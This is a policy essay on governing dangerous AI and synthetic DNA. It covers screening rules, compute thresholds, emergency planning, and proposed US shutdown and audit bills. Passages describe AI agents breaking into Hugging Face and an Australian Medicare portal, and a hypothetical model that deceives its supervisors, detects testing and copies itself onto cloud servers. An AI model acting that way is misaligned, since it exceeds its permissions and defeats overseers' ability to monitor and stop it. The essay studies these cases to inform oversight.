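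An attacker may not need to steal a dangerous germ. In 2002, scientists in New York announced that they had built a working poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Rules about who may keep dangerous germs do little to stop someone from building one, so biosecurity specialists turned their attention to the companies that sell synthetic DNA.

Most of these companies compare each order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, staff investigate the customer before deciding whether to make the DNA. Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, calls voluntary screening "largely an honor system" in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the customer.

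#### The 2026 rules

The US government issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010 and revised it in 2023, and President Biden then made screening a condition of research funding, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025. The White House published it on 5 November 2026, 15 months after his deadline, and it takes full effect in October 2027.

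*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must check its customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested. It must also report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole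 institution.

This is better than an honour system, but a determined buyer could still get round it in several ways. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting by the journal *Science*, relays objections from American specialists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said that someone could buy many short fragments from different companies and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worried about the benchtop machines that laboratories already own, which the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to replace or buy back. She also pointed out that scientists can modify an organism's DNA without synthesizing it from scratch.

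The biggest gap is that privately funded buyers are exempt. Senator Tom Cotton's bill would have the Commerce Department require every gene synthesis provider to screen its orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, and the House has its own bill. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American companies that make DNA signed an open letter in favour of a legal requirement, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Congress had not passed either bill by mid-November. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that an American law might also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

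#### Lists that go out of date

No list of dangerous germs in 2019 could have included the virus that causes COVID-19. AI makes this problem worse by helping people design sequences that do not closely resemble anything in nature. In October 2025 researchers reported that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past screening software in computer tests, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers did not show that the proteins would be dangerous if made, and the software companies released fixes before the paper appeared. In August 2026 another team reported 16 working viruses with AI-designed genomes. These viruses infect only bacteria, but the result suggests that lists of natural pathogens will cover a shrinking share of what people can make.

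One answer is to screen sequences for what they do, regardless of what they resemble. Suppliers were due to start doing this on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, complained that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do it. Under the November policy, NIST will, if funding allows, maintain both the list of worrying sequences and the algorithm for identifying them.

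Advocates of screening do not expect to catch everything. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim to have more than 80 percent of suppliers screening by 2030 and to keep attackers from knowing which suppliers might let an order through. A nuclear inspector would be alarmed if up to a fifth of the world's enrichment plants were exempt from inspection, but for DNA, a good chance of catching an attacker may be the most that a government can achieve.

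### AI chips and model weights

AI chips are more like uranium than DNA is, because very few factories can make the most advanced ones and a developer needs an enormous number to train a frontier model. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the largest computing clusters may contain hundreds of thousands of them. Data centres on that scale use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space. Officials could register each chip by serial number and visit to check that it is where the owner claims. Smugglers do get chips past American export controls, but smuggling enough for a frontier data centre is much harder than smuggling a few crates.

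Officials have no similar way to control model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds every file where it should be still can't tell whether a thief has a copy. Running the model also takes far fewer chips than training it did.

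Often no theft is necessary, because developers publish their weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that measures AI progress, shows how long it takes for published models to catch up with the best private ones:

| What Epoch AI compared | When it reported | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
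| General ability | May 2026 | About 4 months |
| Assembling IKEA furniture from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared scores on public and private tests and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost half. A measured gap of four months would then really be about eight. None of these figures measures the ability to help with biological weapons, and that ability might spread on a different schedule.

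Even so, models that trail the frontier by half a year can do serious damage. In late October 2026, Epoch AI reported an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The makers of the Firefox browser publish the code that fixes a security flaw before most users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to develop attacks on browsers that had not yet been updated, and succeeded for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each.

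Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which could keep releasing them even if the United States licensed every American developer.

### How a compute threshold wears out

A compute threshold, like the IAEA's 25-kilogram figure for uranium, is a measurable quantity used to decide what needs watching. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes very little, but the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as developers find better methods.

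Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, the threshold in California's law, and that training becomes *g* times more efficient each year. After *t* years, it takes 10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ operations. This reaches 10²⁵ when *g*ᵗ = 10, which means *t* = log 10 ÷ log *g*.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time to fall to 10²⁵ | Time to fall to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
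| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

The true rate is uncertain. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. A sixfold reduction a year is slightly above that range, but the study's data ended in 2023, before developers had widely adopted methods such as training models to reason step by step. The study also measured how well models predict text, and the computation needed for a dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly.

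Actual models show the same erosion. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 after roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ training operations. In December 2025 DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 146 after about 4.2 × 10²⁴. It was much more capable with a fifth of the computation, which implies that training efficiency grew at least 1.8-fold a year. The true rate was probably far higher, because matching GPT-4 would have taken even less computation.

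California's threshold already separates models of similar ability. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, well above the threshold. It scored 147, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3.2, which used less than a hundredth of the computation. GPT-5 scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would also put it below the threshold. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative because the companies do not publish them, and DeepSeek may have saved computation by learning from other companies' models. A pending federal bill would set the threshold at 10²⁵, which would still not cover DeepSeek-V3.2.

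Lawmakers could keep lowering the computation threshold, but they would eventually be regulating universities and small firms. The June executive order avoids this problem by relying on tests of what a model can do. However, officials cannot run those tests until the model exists, whereas a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts training. A threshold therefore makes more sense as a way to decide early whose models to test than as a definition of which models are dangerous.

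### What carries over from weapons control

| | Nuclear material | Germs | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it scarce? | Yes | No; laboratories can grow or build them | Yes | Not once someone publishes or steals them |
| Does it need a large site? | Yes | No | Yes, to train a frontier model | No |
| Can inspectors measure the stock? | Yes, by weight | Not usefully | Yes, by counting | No |
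| What might give it away? | Radiation, particles, big plants | Little, until people fall ill | Electricity use, big buildings | Little, until someone uses them |

Governments can reuse the parts of weapons control that deal with physical things and places. Export controls, equipment registers and inspections of large sites suit AI chips. Guarding a model's weights as closely as plutonium also makes sense while only one company has them. Companies that rent out computing power could check their customers, as DNA suppliers do.

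The methods used to account for nuclear material and recover it when it is lost do not work for an AI model's weights. Police can search for stolen plutonium and take it back, but if weights leak, finding one copy does not show that there are no others. Officials also cannot define dangerous AI by a fixed quantity and keep that definition for decades. They therefore cannot plan on keeping a particular AI capability away from everyone indefinitely, as they have nearly managed to do with the atomic bomb.

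### Block, adapt or delay

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang nevertheless propose AI non-proliferation, alongside separate ideas for deterring rival governments. Toner summarises their non-proliferation plan as tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of dangerous models, and building in safeguards that stop models from helping attackers. The case for it is that some terrorists would certainly use a dangerous model, and a single success with an engineered disease could kill millions. If defences cannot stop every attack, it is better to keep such models out of attackers' hands.

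Toner accepts most of that reasoning but not the conclusion. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first a government would only have to watch large stockpiles and enrichment plants, but eventually it would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. AI policy faces the same difficulty whenever it tries to control a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a beginner attack the power grid. Policies that target the most advanced systems are more realistic. Export controls cannot stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but they can limit how many organisations are able to build the largest clusters.

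Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They regard a government intervention as "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before there is evidence of harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic fits all three criteria fairly well. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that non-proliferation would require more and more such measures, including limits on open-weight models, and that one breakthrough that made training cheaper could make them all ineffective. By then the country might have neglected its other defences.

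Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download. Defenders adopted them too, and software became safer. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that teenagers once brought down major websites. The Firefox experiment suggests a further difficulty, because the attacker learned where to look from the defenders' own fix.

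Resilience is harder to build in biology than in software, because an update can't fix a population's vulnerabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, all of which governments can make harder to get. A 2025 trial of whether AI models helped novices with laboratory work gives them some support. A later analysis, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models often gave wrong advice. But that means bad advice held the novices back as well as lack of practical skill, and newer models will probably give better advice.

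Toner proposes using the delay to prepare. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could, for example, help utilities rebuild their computer security, stockpile protective equipment, or develop vaccines that work against many viruses. She thinks limited controls on access are worthwhile if they lengthen the buffer, and so are tests that give earlier warning. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had similarly argued that controlling who gets AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

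The weak point of this plan is speed. The new DNA screening policy will take full effect about 29 months after President Trump ordered it, even though it had an earlier policy to build on. The lag in hacking ability is only six or seven months. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan have a similar problem, since they describe the federal government as poor at the coordination that resilience requires. Non-proliferation is tempting partly because it requires much less of the rest of government.

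On the available evidence, Toner's approach seems the most realistic, provided work begins well before a dangerous model appears. Many of the defences, such as hospital back-up systems and better disease monitoring, would be worth having even if the forecast were wrong.

### Gatekeeper or organiser?

If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, a central authority should be a gatekeeper with the power to inspect data centres, trace chips and stop a release. It could concentrate on a few dozen companies. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument supports an authority that organises defences instead. It would need money for thousands of hospitals, utilities and local governments, and staff who know how to work with them. It would need little power over AI companies, so it would be more like FEMA than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

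Under Toner's approach, the gatekeeper tests frontier models and briefly restricts the dangerous ones, and the organiser uses that time to prepare. The June order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer's other partners get it. If a comparable open-weight model follows about six months after release, most of the preparation time comes after the gatekeeper has finished, so the organiser should have the test results on the first day.

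Secrecy could easily prevent that. The NSA's tests are classified, and a gatekeeper has good reasons not to tell attackers what a model can do, but a hospital's computer staff need roughly the same information to protect its systems. This conflict would remain even if one agency did both jobs. A rule could settle it, for example by requiring the gatekeeper to give the organiser, within a few days of any finding, an unclassified list of the systems at risk and an estimate of when open-weight models will catch up.

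The sequence works only for misuse. Toner excludes loss of control from her argument because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. That danger would probably appear first in a frontier model, possibly before its release, so only a gatekeeper with access to the developer could catch it early. But if an open-weight model were the first to reach a dangerous capability, the organiser would have to manage without the gatekeeper and rely on the defences already in place, because there would be no delay in which to build more.

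## What would a plan for an AI emergency contain?

Somebody has to work out in advance which defences a country will need and who will run them. Most of this work is routine. A preparedness body writes plans, keeps contact lists current, signs up specialists, runs exercises, and fixes the problems found in them. Its planners can start from a few imagined emergencies, or from a list of things a government should be able to do in many kinds of emergency.

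### Planning by scenario

Wasil and colleagues consider three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they describe a plausible course of events, ask how the federal government could detect and respond to it, and list what is missing.

A detailed scenario can expose a bad assumption in a plan. In the loss-of-control scenario with the worried employees, a company's new AI system speeds up its research about tenfold. Tests suggest that the system will soon be able to deceive the scientists who supervise it, and it can recognise when it is being tested. It mostly behaves like a helpful assistant, but its evaluators doubt they could tell if it were lying. A planner who had intended to test the model before deciding what to do would learn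 that the results might not be reliable enough to decide anything.

The weakness of this method is that real emergencies seldom match the planned scenarios. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) gives the example of Britain, where pandemic influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19. The choice of scenarios can also distort a plan. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that American planners used in the 2000s involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also skewed towards it.

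### Planning by capability

Mengesha and colleagues propose using many more scenarios, chosen for variety instead of likelihood. The scenarios cover four kinds of crisis: loss of control, dangerous concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-driven cyberattacks. Within each kind, the team varies three yes-or-no features, which give eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the features are whether anyone intends the harm, whether only a few people have the capability, and whether the AI system acts without human approval. The team collected nearly 30 scenarios in all.

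They then listed 65 capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For every scenario, a rater asks three questions about each capability:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

The rater also scores how much the capability would help and how much harm it would do to others, each on a three-point scale. A government can then search the results according to its own priorities. It might look for capabilities that help in the most scenarios without serious side effects, or only for those that could change the outcome of the worst scenarios.

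The team's own members have rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities so far, each no more than twice. They found that a government would usually need to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. The gap between what a government would need in the scenarios and what it could improvise was widest for loss of control (62 percent) and concentration of power (57 percent). It was smaller for biological attacks (38 percent) and cyberattacks (36 percent), probably because governments already have health agencies and cyber defenders.

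In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, which makes partial preparation much less valuable than it looks. If each of the 12 had a 90 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would work would be only 28 percent (0.9¹²). At 99 percent each, it would be 89 percent.

The team also compared several sets of priorities. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost all of them. But when the team counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32 percent.

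These numbers are a few people's guesses about actions that no government has yet taken, and Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the rankings tentative. A full version would require thousands of expert judgements. Even then, it would show only what a government needs, so someone would still have to check what it already has. The method also does not specify when to act. It is most useful for deciding what to build. A few detailed scenarios can then test whether the pieces work together.

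### From the first warning to the review

One of the paper's examples is an unreleased model that copies itself onto computers rented from a cloud company. A plan would have to cover each stage of the response.

**Detection and reporting.** The developer might notice odd network traffic, the cloud company might notice a strange customer, and an employee might be worried, but none of them would see the whole problem. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular government interviews with employees at frontier developers, and a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. The SIF's planned early-warning system could take companies' reports, but a cloud company or a worried employee would also need to be able to use it. All three reports should reach the same duty officer, at any hour.

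**Who decides.** Mengesha and colleagues propose naming a lead institution in advance for each kind of crisis. The plan should also name an official, with deputies who can act if that person can't be reached. In a 2000 exercise that simulated a plague outbreak in Denver, officials tried to make urgent decisions on conference calls with dozens of people.

The official also needs to know when the plan applies. Developers' own policies could supply some of the triggers, because many commit the company to particular safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025. But the thresholds differ substantially from company to company, and outsiders cannot reliably check whether a model has crossed one. Companies can also revise their policies, so the government would need triggers that it controls.

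**Technical verification.** Somebody has to establish whether the model copied itself, where the copies are, and what they can reach. Most of the evidence would be in the developer's and the cloud company's logs, so the plan should specify which records the specialists will need, in what format, and who can read them. It should also set a time limit. If the specialists cannot agree within three hours, the official needs a default action, such as disconnecting the suspect computers while the investigation continues.

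**Containment** would begin with whoever controls the computers. The developer can withdraw the original model, but only the cloud company can quickly cut off the rented computers, and a copy might already have moved to another provider. A plan could list the main providers, their emergency contacts, and the legal basis for any order, since the government may have no clear power to compel a shutdown. It should also identify the hospitals and utilities that depend on a model, because switching it off could cause another emergency.

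**Public communication.** An AI plan could choose a technical spokesperson in advance and prepare messages on what people should do, such as which services to avoid. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operator and officials gave conflicting accounts of the danger. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area. Confusion eased after Harold Denton, a senior federal nuclear regulator, became the main source of technical information.

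**Recovery and review.** Officials would have to decide when the developer could restart the model and what evidence of a repair they would accept. They would also need the logs intact, but engineers may want to wipe an infected machine. CNAS recommends a standing mechanism for reviewing incidents. Many technology companies already hold "blameless" reviews, which encourage honesty by letting staff describe their mistakes without fear of punishment. But a government review could not promise immunity to a company that had knowingly ignored a danger.

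### Finding experts in time

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report from the legal research institute LawAI, concludes that most of the experts a government would need in an AI crisis work outside it. Even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year. Many AI researchers in the United States are not citizens and so cannot get a clearance. Others hold shares or options in AI companies, which can create a conflict of interest under federal rules, and few would sell them for a three-week job.

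Each existing way for the government to bring in outside workers excludes some useful people. One lets it borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, but not from companies. Another lets it bring in consultants from companies, but they can't do work that regular employees already do.

LawAI makes six proposals, including an inventory of the experts that agencies already employ, faster clearances, and contracts that keep specialists on call. The most ambitious is a reserve of experts whom the government would vet before a crisis. Members would train together and have job protection like that of military reservists.

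The AI National Security Strategic Reserve, which the White House ordered in June 2026, is similar. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes its members as "top non-governmental experts". The June memorandum set no deadline for having the reserve ready, and its paragraph on the reserve does not mention clearances, pay or job protection, which will determine whether anyone can report for duty within a day.

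A reserve would also have to deal with divided loyalties. The people who best understand a failing model probably work for the company that made it, and that company will want them working for it during the crisis. Experts from a competitor would be more independent, but the developer would be reluctant to show them its secrets. University and nonprofit researchers avoid both problems, but fewer of them have worked on the largest models. The government could use the developer's staff to stop the model and have reservists with no stake in the company check what they say.

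### China's four phases

China has added AI to the national emergency system it already used for floods and epidemics. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that Chinese law divides emergency work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor.

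In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to companies offering generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The severity levels are worth copying because they let officials agree in advance who takes over as an incident gets worse.

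The content is less impressive than the structure. Zhang and colleagues found that Chinese rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks, and cite a survey which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

The Chinese government can nevertheless act quickly. In early 2026, many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a user's computer. The national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Central regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. An American President could give federal agencies a similar order, but state governments and private companies could ignore it.

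Central control is less effective at getting people to report bad news. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a computer network that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to the national authorities. In December 2019, local officials in Wuhan kept the first COVID-19 cases out of the network, and officials in Beijing reportedly learned of the outbreak from leaked documents. An engineer at a Chinese AI company or a manager at an American one may have similar reasons to delay reporting a problem.

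### Two late warnings

An incident in July 2026 shows how slowly warnings can spread. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July. Hugging Face raised the alarm on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out its own role. OpenAI's disclosure followed on 21 July, according to CNAS.

In Australia, an OpenAI agent researching health spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, without the victim noticing. The table combines the dates that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave with government emails and messages released to parliament, as set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

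| Date in 2026 | Who knew or told whom | Days after access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | An agent enters the portal; neither OpenAI nor the government notices | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber security centre | 89 |
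| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 93 |
| 23 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

(The released documents put the access in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time.)

The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But a dangerous incident could have happened the same way.

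OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). That explains some of the 29 days, but the company could have sent a preliminary warning and corrected it later. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email arrived, though Altman may not have known about the incident.

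The longest delay came before OpenAI found the incident, so a reporting deadline would not have shortened it. If a 72-hour limit had applied from when OpenAI recorded the breach, Australia would have heard 58 days after the access instead of 84. Shortening the first 55 days would require developers to monitor their agents better and agencies to monitor their own websites better.

The government's own delays matter too. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours until the agency's daily mailbox check, and staff didn't begin to confirm the flaw until after the weekend. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, later said attackers now exploit a newly found flaw within about ten hours. On that estimate, an attacker could have found and used the same flaw before anyone opened the email.

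The politicians' accounts also differed. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026) reports that the premiers of New South Wales and Victoria said the breach had affected agencies in their states, but Marles said the agent had used those agencies' websites as any member of the public might.

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. It plans compulsory, time-limited reporting, an agreed channel for notifications, and some protection for companies that report promptly. It intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech account, says OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament they would welcome a duty to report break-ins by their agents.

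### Scoring an exercise

CNAS recommends regular tabletop exercises, in which officials, companies and nonprofit groups talk through an imagined incident. These are cheap and help participants get to know each other. But a participant can say "we would notify Services Australia" without discovering that the message would go to a mailbox that staff check only once a day. A drill in which someone sends the message would reveal the delay.

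FEMA's standard method asks evaluators to rate each capability on a four-step scale, from one that staff perform without difficulty to one they cannot perform at all. For an AI emergency, evaluators should also time each stage and compare it with a limit they set beforehand. Suppose that officials have six hours to stop the suspicious training run in Texas. These illustrative limits would leave them half an hour to spare:

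| Stage | Limit | Result in the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Warning reaches the duty officer | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Duty officer reaches the official who decides | 60 minutes | 130 minutes |
| Specialists verify the evidence | 180 minutes | 140 minutes |
| The company or the government stops the run | 60 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Total | 330 minutes | 330 minutes |

This team's total time is within the limit, but the team should fail because it took more than two hours to find the person in charge. Its speed in other stages hid this delay, and it would have missed the deadline if the evidence had been harder to verify. Evaluators should therefore pass a team only if it passes every stage.

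The scoring of emergency exercises should also cover whether officials were right to shut a system down. Some exercises should involve a harmless fault, and shutting down a hospital's software because of one should count as a serious mistake. Otherwise, officials will learn that shutting the system down is always the right answer. Organisers can make exercises more realistic by giving no notice, removing a key official, or having the company's lawyers refuse to hand over the logs. People from outside the agency should do the scoring, because its own staff have an interest in a good result.

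Exercises help only if someone fixes the problems they reveal. In 2016 British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country was not ready for a severe one. By June 2020, when COVID-19 had killed tens of thousands of people in Britain, the government had fully dealt with only eight of the exercise's 22 lessons. Each lesson needs a named person, a deadline and a budget, and the next exercise should test whether the fix works.

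Even a plan that passes can go out of date. Mengesha and colleagues point out that American planning scenarios written in the mid-2000s kept shaping the national list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. They suggest agreeing in advance on events that would prompt a revision. For AI, these might include the release of an open-weight model with a new dangerous ability, or a change in who controls the main data centres. The contact list needs checking much more often, because agency heads can change several times between revisions.

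## Which new federal AI authorities are proposed, and who would hold them to account?

A plan can name the official who decides whether to shut down a model, but only Congress can give that official clear legal power to do it. By early December 2026, members of Congress had introduced several bills that would grant that power. None had passed either chamber, and all will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them under the new Democratic majorities.

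The first two proposals came in 2024. In March, Gladstone AI, a small consultancy, published an action plan that the State Department had commissioned. It called for a regulator that would license the training and release of powerful models and have emergency powers to stop dangerous ones. In December, a bipartisan group of senators introduced a narrower bill, *Preserving American Dominance*, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department under a Senate-confirmed under secretary. That Congress ended two weeks later without voting on the bill.

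### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company only if the computing power used to develop its system costs more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

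The amount of computation needed to meet the cost test rises as chip prices fall. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Halving the rental price would double that threshold, while better training methods keep lowering the computation that a dangerous model needs. The department would have to revise the test by rule within 90 days and every year after that, so it could correct for these changes if it tracked them.

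Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would report a "covered incident" to the department within 15 days of learning about it. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
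- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.

The secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The order must be proportionate and could range from slowing the system down to shutting it off. A company that broke the ordinary rules could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order, up to $20 million.

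The secretary can give an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". If a terrorist were using a model to design a pathogen, the department might have to wait until people had died before giving an order, unless it could describe the model's help as a loss of control.

The bill might not cover the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI described the attack as part of an internal evaluation of its models' hacking skills, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Government lawyers could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing",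 and OpenAI's lawyers would rely on that phrase.

The revenue test is another obstacle. One of the models involved was unreleased and had earned no revenue, though the agents also used a GPT model. The same problem would arise with the Texas training run, because that model has no customers. The department could widen the definitions of a covered company and a covered system by rule, but it could not change the definition of an incident, so only Congress could remove the exception for testing.

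### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on the same day as the kill switch bill. Most of the bill deals with transparency and audits. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and larger developers have more duties.

| Developer | Money over the past 36 months | Main duties |
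|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Undergo continuous assessment by an evaluator that Commerce has licensed |

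A licensed evaluator would judge whether the company's safety framework was good enough, whereas the yearly auditor would check only whether the company followed it. The evaluator would send its reports to Commerce and the company at the same time, at least every six months, which the White House Accord does not require.

The incident rule is also stricter than the one in the Kill Switch Act. Loss of control counts as an incident even if it happens during a test. If the Hugging Face attack qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 23 July, three days after it concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

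The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to be of a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion of damage. The model would have to contribute by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. This power could stop the Texas run before it did any harm, provided the company had used enough computation and the NSA could show a risk on that scale.

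The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without warning if the danger was too close. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue it, the secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding. Anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

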